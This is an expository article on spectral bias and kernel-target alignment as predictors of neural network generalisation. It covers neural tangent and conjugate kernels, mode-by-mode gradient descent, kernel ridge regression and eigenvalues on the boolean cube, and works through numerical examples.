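# Spectral bias and kernel-target alignment as predictors of how well neural networks generalise

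## Kernels, eigenfunctions and what gradient descent does to each

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent trains the network by changing the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on a set of training examples. Large networks often have far more weights than examples, enough to fit even random labels. But when the labels are real, these networks tend to generalise, meaning that they give good answers on inputs outside the training set. Classical statistics did not predict this, since it associates having that many adjustable weights with overfitting.

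One attempt to explain how well neural networks generalise uses kernels. A kernel is a function K(x, x') that scores the similarity of two inputs, and statisticians have long used kernels to fit functions to data. Each kernel has an associated list of functions, ranked from easiest to hardest to learn with that kernel. Spectral bias is the tendency to learn the functions near the top of the list first. Alignment is the degree to which the target function, the true function from inputs to outputs, is made up of functions near the top. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) connected this older theory to neural networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel* by proving that, as a network's layers become infinitely wide, gradient descent on its weights becomes a kernel method with a fixed kernel. If real networks behave roughly as they do in this limit, we could use the kernel to predict which targets a network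 will learn well.

### Kernels as operators

To find the ranked list, treat the kernel as an operator, that is, a rule that turns one function into another. Let p be the distribution that the inputs come from. The operator turns a function g into the function

(Kg)(x) = average over x' of K(x, x') g(x'),

where x' ranges over inputs from p. The new value at x is a sum of the old values, each weighted by its input's similarity to x. Most functions change shape under this operation. A few come back with the same shape, multiplied by a constant:

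Kφ_i = λ_i φ_i.

These functions φ_i are the eigenfunctions, or modes, of the kernel, and the constants λ_i are its eigenvalues, numbered from the largest down. By convention each mode has an average square of 1, and the product of two different modes averages to zero. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, write the target in terms of the modes as

f(x) = v_1 φ_1(x) + v_2 φ_2(x) + …,

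where the coefficient v_i is the average of f(x)φ_i(x). The squares of the coefficients add up to the average square of the target, so v_i² measures how much of the target lies along mode i. It is the target power in that mode.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two inputs, a and b, each occurring half the time, and a kernel with K(a, a) = K(b, b) = 1.01 and K(a, b) = 0.99. The two inputs are nearly identical under this kernel. One mode is the constant function, equal to 1 at both inputs, with eigenvalue (1.01 + 0.99)/2 = 1. The other is the difference function, equal to 1 at a and −1 at b, with eigenvalue (1.01 − 0.99)/2 = 0.01. A "level" target with values 1 at a and 0.8 at b has coefficient 0.9 on the constant mode and 0.1 on the difference mode, so about 99% of its power is in the constant mode. A "contrast" target with values 1 at a and −0.8 at b has these coefficients swapped,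 so about 99% of its power is in the difference mode.

The modes depend on both the kernel and the data distribution. If the kernel stays the same but a turns up 90% of the time, the small eigenvalue drops from 0.01 to about 0.0036. Its mode is no longer an even contrast, because the value at b is about nine times the value at a, with the opposite sign. *The Effect of the Input Density Distribution on Kernel-Based Classifiers* (Williams and Seeger, 2000) drew attention to this dependence well before anyone applied it to deep networks. It also showed how to estimate the modes in practice. One computes the n × n table of kernel values between n sampled inputs, and as n grows, the table's eigenvalues (divided by n) and eigenvectors converge to the operator's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions.

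The standard example is data on a circle. Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explains that when the data are uniformly distributed, the modes of a network with one hidden layer are sine and cosine waves, and lower-frequency waves have larger eigenvalues. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, solved the same problem for data whose density varies around the circle. The modes are still waves within each stretch of constant density, but their local frequency is proportional to the square root of the density, so a mode oscillates twice as fast where the data are four times as dense. A single mode can therefore contain fine detail in a dense region and coarse detail in a sparse one.

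So "low frequency" describes the easy modes in certain symmetric cases but can mislead elsewhere. In *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) trained models to solve a simple physical equation, taking a vector of forces to a vector of displacements. For a model consisting of a single matrix, the speed at which training removes the error in any direction depends only on how much the input data vary in that direction. Such a model learns low frequencies first when the inputs are smooth, but learns all frequencies at the same rate when the inputs vary equally at all of them, even though the equation is the same. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) contains a similar argument for very deep networks, in which low-frequency bias is a special case of a bias toward the principal modes of the dataset.

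### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression is the usual way to learn a function from n examples with a kernel. It looks for the function f̂ that minimises the sum of two terms: the squared errors on the examples, and δ times a complexity penalty. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, use this form, and in terms of modes the penalty is

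c_1²/λ_1 + c_2²/λ_2 + …,

where c_i is the coefficient of f̂ along mode i. Dividing by the eigenvalue makes the hard modes expensive. In the two-input example, the penalty for representing the level target exactly is 0.81/1 + 0.01/0.01 = 1.81. For the contrast target it is 0.01/1 + 0.81/0.01 = 81.01, though the two targets are equally large.

The minimisation has an explicit solution,

f̂(x) = k(x) (K_n + δI)⁻¹ y,

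in which y lists the n observed outputs, K_n is the table of similarities among the examples, k(x) is the row of similarities between x and the examples, and I is the identity matrix. The number δ is the ridge. With δ = 0 the solution passes exactly through every example, and among all functions that do so it has the smallest penalty.

### From a very wide network to a kernel

A network's output is a complicated function of its weights. Over a small enough change in the weights, though, a straight line is a good approximation. Write θ for the full list of weights and θ_0 for their random starting values. The first-order expansion is

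f̂(x; θ) ≈ f̂(x; θ_0) + ∇f̂(x; θ_0) · (θ − θ_0),

where the gradient ∇f̂ records how the output at x responds to a nudge in each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights. It remains as nonlinear in x as the original network, which is why it can still fit complicated functions.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the kernel of this linear model:

K(x, x') = ∇f̂(x; θ_0) · ∇f̂(x'; θ_0).

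Two inputs count as similar when the same changes to the weights move both outputs together. The NTK describes the training of all layers of a very wide network. Freezing every layer except the last leaves only the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights, which gives the conjugate kernel (CK), also known as the NNGP kernel. The expansion is then exact, because the output is linear in those weights. In the recursion that Jacot and colleagues derived, the NTK is the sum of the CK, which accounts for the learning done by the last layer, and a term for the learning done by the layers below it.

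The CK also describes networks before training. Random weights define a random function, and Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, point out that for a very wide network this function has independent random coefficients along the modes of the CK, with average square λ_i. Untrained networks therefore already express modes with large eigenvalues strongly.

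In a wide network, the weights stay close enough to θ_0 for the expansion to hold because so many of them contribute to the output that each needs to move only a little for the output to change a lot. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proves that, with a small enough step size, the gap between the network and its expansion stays within a bound proportional to one over the square root of the width throughout training. In the paper's experiments, a convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 images of the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, behaved much like its linear version. The gap grew with the size of the dataset, however, so the width needed depends on how much data there is. The expansion also rules out feature learning, in which training substantially changes the kernel, and many practical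 networks learn features.

### Gradient descent, one mode at a time

With a fixed kernel, one can follow training exactly. Take the simplest setting, in which the network trains on the whole population: every step uses the average error over p itself, as if data were unlimited. The loss is the average of (f̂(x) − f(x))², and a gradient step of size α changes the weights by

−2α × average over x' of (f̂(x') − f(x')) ∇f̂(x').

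To get the change in the output at some input x, multiply by ∇f̂(x). The product of the two gradients is the kernel, so the output at x changes by

−2α × average over x' of K(x, x') (f̂(x') − f(x')).

This is the operator K acting on the error. Writing e_t for the error function f̂ − f after t steps, the whole of training reduces to

e_(t+1) = e_t − 2αK e_t.

Now expand the error in modes, with coefficient a_i(t) along φ_i. The operator multiplies each mode by its own eigenvalue and never mixes one mode with another. Each coefficient therefore follows its own equation,

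a_i(t+1) = (1 − 2αλ_i) a_i(t),

and after t steps a_i(t) = (1 − 2αλ_i)^t a_i(0). Yang and Salman give this result for both kernels: K is the CK when only the last layer trains, and the NTK when all layers do. Training converges only if every factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires α to be smaller than 1/λ_1. The easiest mode thus sets a speed limit for all the others.

In the earlier example with two inputs, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01. With a step size of α = 0.25, the error in the constant mode halves at every step, since 1 − 2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, and falls by 99% within 7 steps. The error in the difference mode is multiplied by 0.995 at each step and takes 919 steps to fall as much. A larger step size reduces this number, but gradient descent converges only if α < 1, and even just below that limit the difference mode takes 228 steps.

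How quickly gradient descent fits a whole target depends on how the target's power is distributed across the eigenfunctions. After 7 steps from f̂ = 0, about 1% of the squared error remains for the level target, against 92% for the contrast target. The kernel, the data and the amount of training are the same for both.

Jacot and colleagues measured the same kind of gap on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. For 512 images, the three largest eigenvalues of the NTK were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The top mode was almost constant across images, so the formula predicts that a wide network learns an overall output level about 42 times faster than it learns the first pattern that distinguishes digits. They then set a target that differed from the initial network's output only along the second mode. The network of width 10,000 moved toward it in a nearly straight line, at close to the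 predicted rate. Narrower networks deviated more from that line and, to the researchers' surprise, seemed to converge faster, perhaps because their kernels grew during training.

Stopping early therefore acts as a filter. After t steps, modes with λ_i well above 1/(2αt) are almost fully learned, and modes well below it are barely learned. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) describes the same kind of cut-off for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. If the kernel is frozen, the training time determines the eigenvalue below which modes stay unlearned.

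### Training time and number of examples

None of this yet concerns generalisation. When a network trains on the whole population, training error and test error are the same, and gradient descent eventually learns every mode with a non-zero eigenvalue. With only n examples, training for longer is not enough to recover the target function, because functions that differ elsewhere can agree at all n points.

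Suppose the learner is trained on the output at a but not at b. With α = 0.25, the error at a falls below 1% of its starting size within 7 steps, for either target. Training to convergence gives kernel regression with δ = 0, which predicts 1 at a and 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98, at b. The level target's value at b is 0.8, so the average squared error is only 2% of the target's total power. The contrast target's value at b is −0.8, so the error is 193% of the total power, nearly twice the error from predicting zero everywhere. Further training does not reduce this error, and only a second example would.

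"Spectral bias" can thus mean that modes with larger eigenvalues are learned in fewer training steps, or that they are learned from fewer examples. Simon and colleagues sort earlier research by which of the two it concerns, but the two are easy to confuse. They place Yang and Salman's paper among the work on the number of examples, although its gradient descent equation describes training time on unlimited data. For kernel regression on noise-free data, Canatar and colleagues derived directly that, for any number of examples n, a smaller fraction of the error remains in modes with larger eigenvalues. The exact test-error formulas built on such results contain a threshold κ, the effective regularisation, which falls as n grows and separates the modes already learned from the rest.

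Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021), in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods*, prove a theorem that covers both training time and sample size. Their data lie uniformly on a sphere of high dimension d, where the modes are polynomials and higher degrees have smaller eigenvalues. If training time is between d^j and d^(j+1) and the sample size is between d^s and d^(s+1), the model learns the target's components up to degree j or s, whichever is lower. With between d² and d³ examples, for instance, it learns the components up to degree 2 and then stops improving on new inputs, even as its training error goes to zero.

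The same paper reports that when the target does not change under cyclic shifts of its inputs, a kernel with that symmetry built in generalises better than an ordinary one but fits its training data more slowly. A rapid fall in training error is therefore poor evidence that a kernel suits a task.

### The claim

The claim under examination is that, for a given number of examples, a neural network trained by gradient descent generalises well when most of the target's power v_i² lies in modes with large eigenvalues, and poorly when most of it lies in modes with small ones. The relevant kernel is the CK if only the last layer trains and the NTK if all layers do. Yang and Salman proposed measuring how closely the eigenvalues match the target's squared coefficients, and expected better generalisation where the match is closer. Canatar and colleagues call this match task-model alignment. If the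 claim is right, someone who knows the kernel, the data distribution and the target can tell before training which of two targets a network will learn from fewer examples, or which of two networks suits a given target better.

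## Kernel alignment, and the finding that networks learn low frequencies first (2001–2019)

The claim combines kernel alignment and spectral bias, which were first studied separately. In the early 2000s, kernel researchers looked for ways to tell how well a kernel suits a target. Around 2018, deep learning researchers noticed that networks fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Most of this later work did not start from kernels, and the connection between the two ideas became explicit only in 2019.

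### Scoring a kernel against the labels

Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (2001), proposed a score for problems with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. An ideal kernel for such a problem would give two inputs from the same class a similarity of 1, and two inputs from different classes a similarity of −1. Their score, kernel-target alignment, measures how close the actual table of similarities K_n comes to this ideal:

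A = ⟨K_n, yyᵀ⟩ / (n √⟨K_n, K_n⟩).

Here yyᵀ is the ideal table, whose entries are products of two labels. The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of two tables and adding the results. If each table is treated as a list of numbers, A is the cosine of the angle between the two lists and equals 1 when the kernel is proportional to the ideal one.

Suppose four inputs have labels +1, +1, −1, −1, and the kernel gives each input a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the other member of its class, and 0 with members of the other class. The numerator is 4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 6, and ⟨K_n, K_n⟩ is 4 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 5, so A = 6/(4√5), or about 0.67. If the labels change to +1, −1, +1, −1 and the kernel stays the same, similar inputs have opposite labels. The numerator then drops to 2 and A to about 0.22.

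The score has a simple form in terms of modes. Let λ_i stand for the eigenvalues of the table divided by n, and v_i for the coefficients of the labels along the table's modes. Then

A = (λ_1v_1² + λ_2v_2² + …) / √(λ_1² + λ_2² + …).

The numerator is the average eigenvalue, weighted by the target's power along each eigenvector. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125. The first set of labels lies entirely along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.375, and the second entirely along eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.125. Cristianini and colleagues pointed out that alignment is highest when the labels lie along the top eigenvector and the other eigenvalues are small.

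They also tried to improve kernels this way, by giving more weight to the eigenvectors that best matched the available labels. On a breast cancer dataset with half the labels available, this raised alignment from 0.075 to 0.242 on those labels and from 0.084 to 0.181 on the held-out ones. With only a fifth of the labels available, the procedure overfitted the alignment score, which rose to 0.273 on the available labels but fell from 0.081 to 0.034 on the held-out ones.

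A more basic problem was that the score depends on the constant part of the kernel. Adding 1 to every entry of the four-point table lowers A for the first set of labels from 0.67 to 0.26, although the inputs differ from one another exactly as before. The change only enlarges the eigenvalue of the constant mode. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, fixed this by removing the constant part before computing the score, which gives 0.90 for both versions of the table. They compared both scores with the accuracy of various kernels on five datasets. Both tracked accuracy well on four of them, but on a DNA dataset called Splice the correlation was 0.95 for the centred score and −0.45 for the original. Cortes and colleagues also stated that the 2001 proof linking high alignment to low test error was wrong, and proved a corresponding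 result for the centred score. Their result guarantees that a good predictor exists for a kernel with high alignment, but not that a particular training method will find it.

### From a score to a learning curve

With or without centring, the alignment A settles at a fixed value as n grows, so it cannot be used to predict how many examples are needed to learn a target.

Sollich addressed that question directly in *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* (2001). Gaussian process regression makes the same predictions as kernel ridge regression, with the ridge δ set to the amount of noise the user assumes in the data. Sollich gave the kernel eigenvalues λ_i and drew the target at random, with average powers v_i² along the same modes that could differ from the λ_i. This gave an approximate formula for the whole learning curve, and the exact error formulas of the 2020s use the same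 quantities.

The clearest case has inputs made of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The modes are products of some of these numbers, such as x_1x_4 or x_2x_3x_7. Each extra factor divides the eigenvalue by roughly d, and there are roughly d^s products with s factors. When d is large and n lies between d² and d³, the kernel has learned the products of up to two factors and almost nothing of the rest. The learning curve is therefore a staircase, like the one Ghosh and colleagues later proved for polynomials on a sphere. On each step, the error equals the target power in the modes not yet learned.

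The heights of these steps are the same for every kernel in this family, whereas alignment changes whenever any eigenvalue changes. At least here, the order of the eigenvalues matters more than their exact sizes. The kernel does affect the error between the steps. Target power in the unlearned modes acts like noise on the labels, and if δ is too small, the error can rise before it falls. In simulations with d = 10, Sollich found up to three such bumps in one learning curve.

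Statisticians had meanwhile approached the problem through worst-case guarantees. Caponnetto and De Vito, in *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm* (2007), made two assumptions. The eigenvalues λ_i fall in proportion to i^(−b), for some b above 1, and the sum

v_1²/λ_1^c + v_2²/λ_2^c + …

stays below a fixed limit, for some c between 1 and 2. With c = 1, this sum is the complexity penalty of the target. A larger c requires the target to have even less power in modes with small eigenvalues, so c works as a measure of alignment. Caponnetto and De Vito proved that if the ridge grows with n at the right rate, the avoidable part of the test error falls as n^(−bc/(bc+1)). They also proved that no learning method can improve on this rate for every problem in the class. For b = 2, the error falls about as n^(−2/3) when c = 1 (up to a logarithmic factor), and as n^(−4/5) when c =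 2.

If the target power falls as i^(−a), the sum stays finite as long as bc is below a − 1. The best rate is then about n^(−(a−1)/a) for any b between (a − 1)/2 and a − 1. Within that range, kernels with the same modes but different eigenvalues learn the target at the same rate, provided the ridge is tuned for each. So in this theory too, the exact match between eigenvalues and target matters less than one might expect. The theory also leaves out constants and describes the hardest targets in a class, so it does not give the error for a particular dataset at a particular n.

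### Sine waves and digits

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues named spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019, first circulated in 2018). They trained a network with six layers of 256 units to fit a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10, 15, up to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The network fitted the lower frequencies first when all the waves had the same amplitude. It also did so when amplitude rose with frequency, from 0.1 to 1, even though fitting the higher frequencies first would have reduced the error most.

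The gradient descent equation for a fixed kernel implies this small effect of amplitude, because the rate at which a mode's error shrinks does not depend on the size of the error. Rahaman and colleagues had a different explanation, based on how the Fourier components of a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged) fall off at high frequency. They also made small random changes to the weights of trained networks and found that these damaged the high frequencies much more than the low ones.

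Another group independently found the same ordering and called it the frequency principle. *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (Xu, Zhang and Xiao, 2018) stated it for targets in which low frequencies dominate. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested it on the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, using networks up to the size of VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier. "Frequency" here means how quickly the correct output changes as the input image changes, not how fine the detail is within an image.

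A full Fourier transform in a space with hundreds of dimensions is impractical, so Xu and colleagues used two substitutes. First, they looked at frequencies only along the direction in which the images vary most. Second, they averaged the labels over nearby images and treated the average as the low-frequency part of the target and the remainder as the high-frequency part. The low-frequency error fell faster by both measures. In *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2019) extended the theory to deep networks and traced the effect to the smoothness of the functions that networks compute.

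### Frequencies that some networks cannot learn

These experiments showed that networks learn low frequencies first, but not how training time grows with frequency. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated this from the kernel. For a very wide network with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly around a circle, the eigenvalue of a wave with frequency k falls as 1/k², so training time should grow as k². They tested this by training networks on single waves until 5% of the error remained. The measured exponent was 1.94 for both the network covered by the theory and a network with five hidden layers, and 2.11 for one with ten hidden layers and skip connections. For inputs on the surface of a sphere, the predicted growth was about k³, and the measured exponents ranged from 2.74 to 3.13.

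The same calculation revealed an exception to the rule that networks learn low frequencies first. Units in a network usually have a bias, a constant that shifts the point at which the unit switches on, but several theoretical papers had left it out for convenience. Basri and colleagues proved that without biases, a network with one hidden layer has an eigenvalue of zero for every odd frequency from 3 upwards. Such a network can learn cos(4θ) but not cos(3θ), although cos(3θ) varies more slowly. With biases, the network can learn these odd frequencies too, and training takes about as long as for the even ones.

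Frequency and eigenvalue usually rank functions in the same order. In this case they do not, and the network learns the functions with larger eigenvalues first, which suggests that spectral bias depends on eigenvalue rather than on frequency itself.

### A link between training speed and test error

Arora, Du and colleagues were the first to connect the two lines of work, in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019). They started from a 2017 experiment in which networks fit random labels but took longer than with real ones. Existing convergence proofs for gradient descent gave the same speed for all labels, so they could not explain the difference.

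Arora and colleagues considered a wide network with one hidden layer and trained only that layer. They proved that the average squared error on the training examples after t steps of size α is very close to

(1 − 2αλ_1)^(2t) v_1² + (1 − 2αλ_2)^(2t) v_2² + …,

where λ_i and v_i again come from the table of similarities among the examples. This is the mode-by-mode equation for gradient descent, applied to a finite dataset. On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, real labels had most of their power in the top few modes, while random labels had it spread almost evenly. That accounts for the difference in speed. It is also an early measurement of alignment on real data with a kernel derived from a neural network.

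Their other theorem concerns test error. For a loss that ranges from 0 to 1, a network trained to convergence has a test loss of at most about

√((2/n) × yᵀK_n⁻¹y),

and in terms of modes,

yᵀK_n⁻¹y = v_1²/λ_1 + v_2²/λ_2 + ….

This sum is the complexity penalty again, now computed from the labels. In the proof, to fit labels with a penalty of S, the weights have to move a total distance of about √S from their random starting values. A network whose weights have moved only a short way can represent only a limited range of functions.

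Kernel-target alignment multiplies the power in each mode by its eigenvalue, while the bound divides by it, so the two can give very different results. For example, if all of a target's power lies in a mode with eigenvalue 1, moving 1% of it to a second mode with eigenvalue 0.001 lowers alignment only from about 1 to 0.99, but raises the penalty from 1 to about 11. The bound then requires about eleven times as many examples for the same guarantee. Neither figure estimates the actual error, since a learner that ignored the second mode completely would lose only 1% of the power.

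The bound is also loose in other ways. With the kernel from the four-point example, it is 1.15 for the first set of labels and 2 for the second, and both values are useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. The bound should be useless for random labels, and it is at any n, because the expression under the square root averages at least 4. Arora and colleagues found that the bound rose in step with the measured test error as they replaced more of the real labels with random ones. The claim about alignment mostly requires the bound to rank tasks correctly, and it does so here, but this is an easy test because almost any reasonable measure of complexity should separate real labels from random ones.

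Their list of functions that such a network provably learns contains linear functions and even powers, but no odd powers above 1. The network in the theorem has no biases, and the omitted powers match the odd frequencies that Basri and colleagues found to be missing. When Basri and colleagues applied the bound to a network with biases, it was proportional to k/√n for a single wave, so the number of examples needed for a given guarantee grows as k². Training time also grows as k², which helps explain why people came to treat the two kinds of spectral bias as one.

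### Why learning something first is not enough

Many of these papers suggested that networks generalise because they learn simple functions first and so end up with simple functions. This does not follow as it stands, because a network trained to convergence has fitted every training point, including whatever it learned last.

The objection can be made precise for a fixed kernel. Every update adds a weighted sum of the functions K(x, x_1), …, K(x, x_n), one for each example. If K_n is invertible, only one such sum passes through all the examples. Any training procedure that starts from zero, makes only updates of this kind and fits all the examples therefore ends at the same function, with the same predictions on new inputs, even if it fits the modes in reverse order.

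This leaves two ways in which spectral bias could help, and one is early stopping. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to separate two MNIST digits after adding a wave to the labels as noise. When the wave had a high frequency, the error on clean labels fell early in training and then rose as the network began to fit the noise. Making this noise stronger hardly changed the minimum error. Low-frequency noise did much more harm, because the network fit it right away. Basri and colleagues saw the same pattern after randomly changing half of the MNIST labels: test accuracy first improved dramatically and then declined. In these cases the order of learning matters only because someone stops the training in time and the noise lies in modes that the network learns late.

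The other way is through the choice of the final function. Of all the functions that fit the training points, a kernel method with δ = 0 picks the one with the smallest complexity penalty, so the eigenvalues that determine the order of learning also determine which function training ends with. On this view, learning low frequencies first reflects the preference that matters for generalisation but doesn't cause it. In an example from Basri and colleagues, a deep network with no data over part of its input range fills the gap with a slow wave, even though a more direct curve would look simpler.

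Learning some frequencies more easily than others helps a network generalise only if the target function is made up mainly of those frequencies. Basri and colleagues froze the hidden layer of the bias-free network and trained its output layer on 51 points from cos(3θ). The network fit the points perfectly, but it used only even frequencies to do so, and its output between the points was far from cos(3θ).

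Xu and colleagues found a similar failure in an ordinary network trained on the parity function, which multiplies ten inputs that are each +1 or −1. Flipping any single input flips the answer, so all the function's power is at high frequencies. Parity is on the last step of Sollich's staircase because it is the product with the most factors. The network trained on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs and generalised badly to the rest. On a sample that small, parity resembles various low-frequency functions, an effect called aliasing, and Xu and colleagues argue that the network fitted those instead. MNIST labels have most of their power at low frequencies, so aliasing has little effect there. Both networks were biased towards low frequencies, and the outcomes differed because the targets did.

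Noise also limits generalisation. Sollich observed that with δ = 0, a kernel with infinitely many non-zero eigenvalues can fit any amount of noisy data perfectly without ever learning the true function. Having a target that suits the kernel does not prevent this.

### Low frequency and accuracy in image classifiers

If networks generalise because of their bias towards low frequencies, we might expect more accurate networks to compute lower-frequency functions. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) tested this on modern image classifiers in *Spectral Bias in Practice*. They gradually blended one test image into another for many pairs, recorded how the classifier's output changed, and calculated how much of that change was at high frequencies.

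Across six CIFAR-10 models, the more accurate ones computed functions with lower frequencies between images of the same class but higher frequencies between images of different classes. Training a model for longer, giving it more data or using better data augmentation produced the same pattern. Adding mildly blended images to the training set increased both accuracy and the difference between the two frequencies, while adding strongly blended ones reduced both. Good classifiers are therefore smooth within a class and change sharply between classes, so they can't be described as computing low-frequency functions in general.

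Part of this could be a side effect of the classifier's confidence. The measurements used the probabilities that a classifier assigns to each class, and if it puts nearly all the probability on one class for most images, those probabilities have to change abruptly somewhere between a cat and a truck. The results are also less consistent on ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes. The contrast still grew during training, but within-class frequencies fell for some architectures and rose for others. In one network, ResNet50, within-class frequencies were highest for classes whose images differ a lot from one another, which suggests that the right amount of smoothness depends on the class.

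This is all consistent with the claim about eigenvalues. A kernel's modes depend on the data, so a function that is nearly constant within each of several clusters of images can have a large eigenvalue even if it changes sharply between clusters. But the measurements do undermine the use of low frequency as a substitute for a large eigenvalue. Ainslie and colleagues' 2026 experiments with a single-matrix model suggest the same.

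## Yang and Salman compute the spectra of neural network kernels (2019)

If frequency is only a rough substitute for eigenvalue, it is better to compute the eigenvalues directly. Basri and colleagues had done this for networks with one hidden layer, and their main result was how fast the eigenvalues fall. Yang and Salman wanted to know the actual values for networks of any depth, and how they change with the activation function and the size of the random starting weights. They worked mostly with inputs made of bits, because this makes the calculation short and exact.

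### Functions of bits

The boolean cube is the set of all lists of d numbers that are each +1 or −1. It has 2^d members, which are all equally likely here. Sollich found his staircase-shaped learning curve for these inputs.

Any function on the cube can be written as a sum of products of distinct bits, such as x_2 or x_1x_4, each multiplied by a coefficient. No product needs to repeat a bit, because x_i² is always 1. O'Donnell (2012) proves in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that this sum is unique for each function. It is called the function's Fourier expansion, and the products take the place of sine and cosine waves. Multiplying two different products gives a function that averages zero over the cube, and the square of each product averages 1, so the products meet the conventions for modes. A product's degree is the number of bits in it, and the constant function 1 counts as a product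 of no bits, with degree 0.

The majority of three bits, for example, has the expansion

maj(x) = ½x_1 + ½x_2 + ½x_3 − ½x_1x_2x_3.

For the input (1, 1, −1), this gives ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, as it should. Each of the four coefficients has a square of ¼, so three quarters of the target power is in degree 1 and one quarter is in degree 3. (O'Donnell's notes put the split at one half each, which is a slip.)

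Degree measures how easily small changes to the input change the output. The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. For a function whose values are +1 and −1, the average sensitivity equals the average degree, weighted by target power. For the three-bit majority function, that is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. Counting gives the same answer, because no single flip changes the output at the two inputs where all bits agree, and two of the three flips change it at the other six. Parity, the product of all d bits, has a sensitivity of d at every input. Researchers still use this expansion to study newer architectures, as in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026).

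### Why these products are the modes

In a fully connected network, each unit takes in every output of the layer below. A unit in the first layer adds up the inputs with random, normally distributed weights. For two inputs x and x', the sizes of the two sums and the correlation between them depend only on the lengths of x and x' and the angle between them. The same is then true of the CK and the NTK. Every input on the cube has length √d, so only the angle matters, and we can write

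K(x, x') = Φ(c), with c = (x_1x'_1 + … + x_dx'_d)/d.

The overlap c is 1 if the two inputs are identical, 0 if they differ in half their bits and −1 if they differ in all of them. The network's depth, activation function and other properties affect the kernel only through the function Φ.

Now apply the kernel operator to a product φ_S, where S is the set of bits in the product:

(Kφ_S)(x) = average over x' of Φ(c) φ_S(x').

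Let z_i = x_ix'_i, which is +1 where the two inputs agree and −1 where they differ. As x' runs over the cube, so does z, and the overlap c is the average of the z_i. Since x'_i = x_iz_i, the product φ_S(x') splits into φ_S(x) φ_S(z). The first factor does not depend on z, so it comes out of the average:

(Kφ_S)(x) = φ_S(x) × average over z of φ_S(z) Φ((z_1 + … + z_d)/d).

The operator has returned φ_S multiplied by a constant, so φ_S is an eigenfunction. The constant depends only on how many bits are in S, since renumbering the bits leaves the average unchanged. For a product of k bits, the eigenvalue is

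μ_k = average over z of z_1z_2…z_k Φ((z_1 + … + z_d)/d).

The 2^d modes thus share only d + 1 eigenvalues. The modes are the same for every fully connected network, so depth, activation function and starting weights can change only the eigenvalues.

Such a kernel gives x_1x_2 the same eigenvalue as x_1x_97, so it cannot favour relations between neighbouring pixels over relations between distant ones. The proof does not apply to convolutional networks, whose kernels depend on where two inputs agree as well as on how much.

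### An example with three bits

Take d = 3 and Φ(c) = exp(c). Up to a constant factor, this is the CK of a network with one hidden layer and exponential activations. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the average splits into one factor per bit. A bit in the product contributes sinh(1/3) ≈ 0.340, and any other bit contributes cosh(1/3) ≈ 1.056, so

μ_k = sinh(1/3)^k cosh(1/3)^(3−k).

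| Degree | Number of products | Eigenvalue μ_k | Share of the sum of all eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.178 | 43% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.379 | 42% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.122 | 13% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.039 | 1% |

The degree-3 part of the majority function has an eigenvalue about a tenth the size of the degree-1 parts' eigenvalue, so gradient descent on unlimited data needs roughly ten times as many small steps to learn it. The function's complexity penalty is 0.75/0.379 + 0.25/0.039, or about 8.4. The degree-3 part, which holds a quarter of the function's power, contributes over three quarters of this penalty.

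### Fractional variance

The last column of the table is what Yang and Salman call fractional variance. In general, the fractional variance of degree k is

N_kμ_k / (N_0μ_0 + N_1μ_1 + … + N_dμ_d),

where N_k is the number of products of k bits. The denominator always equals Φ(1), the similarity of an input to itself, which is e ≈ 2.718 in the example. Dividing by it removes the overall scale of the kernel, which has no effect on the predictions of kernel regression with δ = 0.

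The name "fractional variance" comes from untrained wide networks, whose outputs have an average power along each mode of the CK equal to that mode's eigenvalue. If the CK has a fractional variance of 42% in degree 1, then on average 42% of the power of the untrained network's output is in linear functions.

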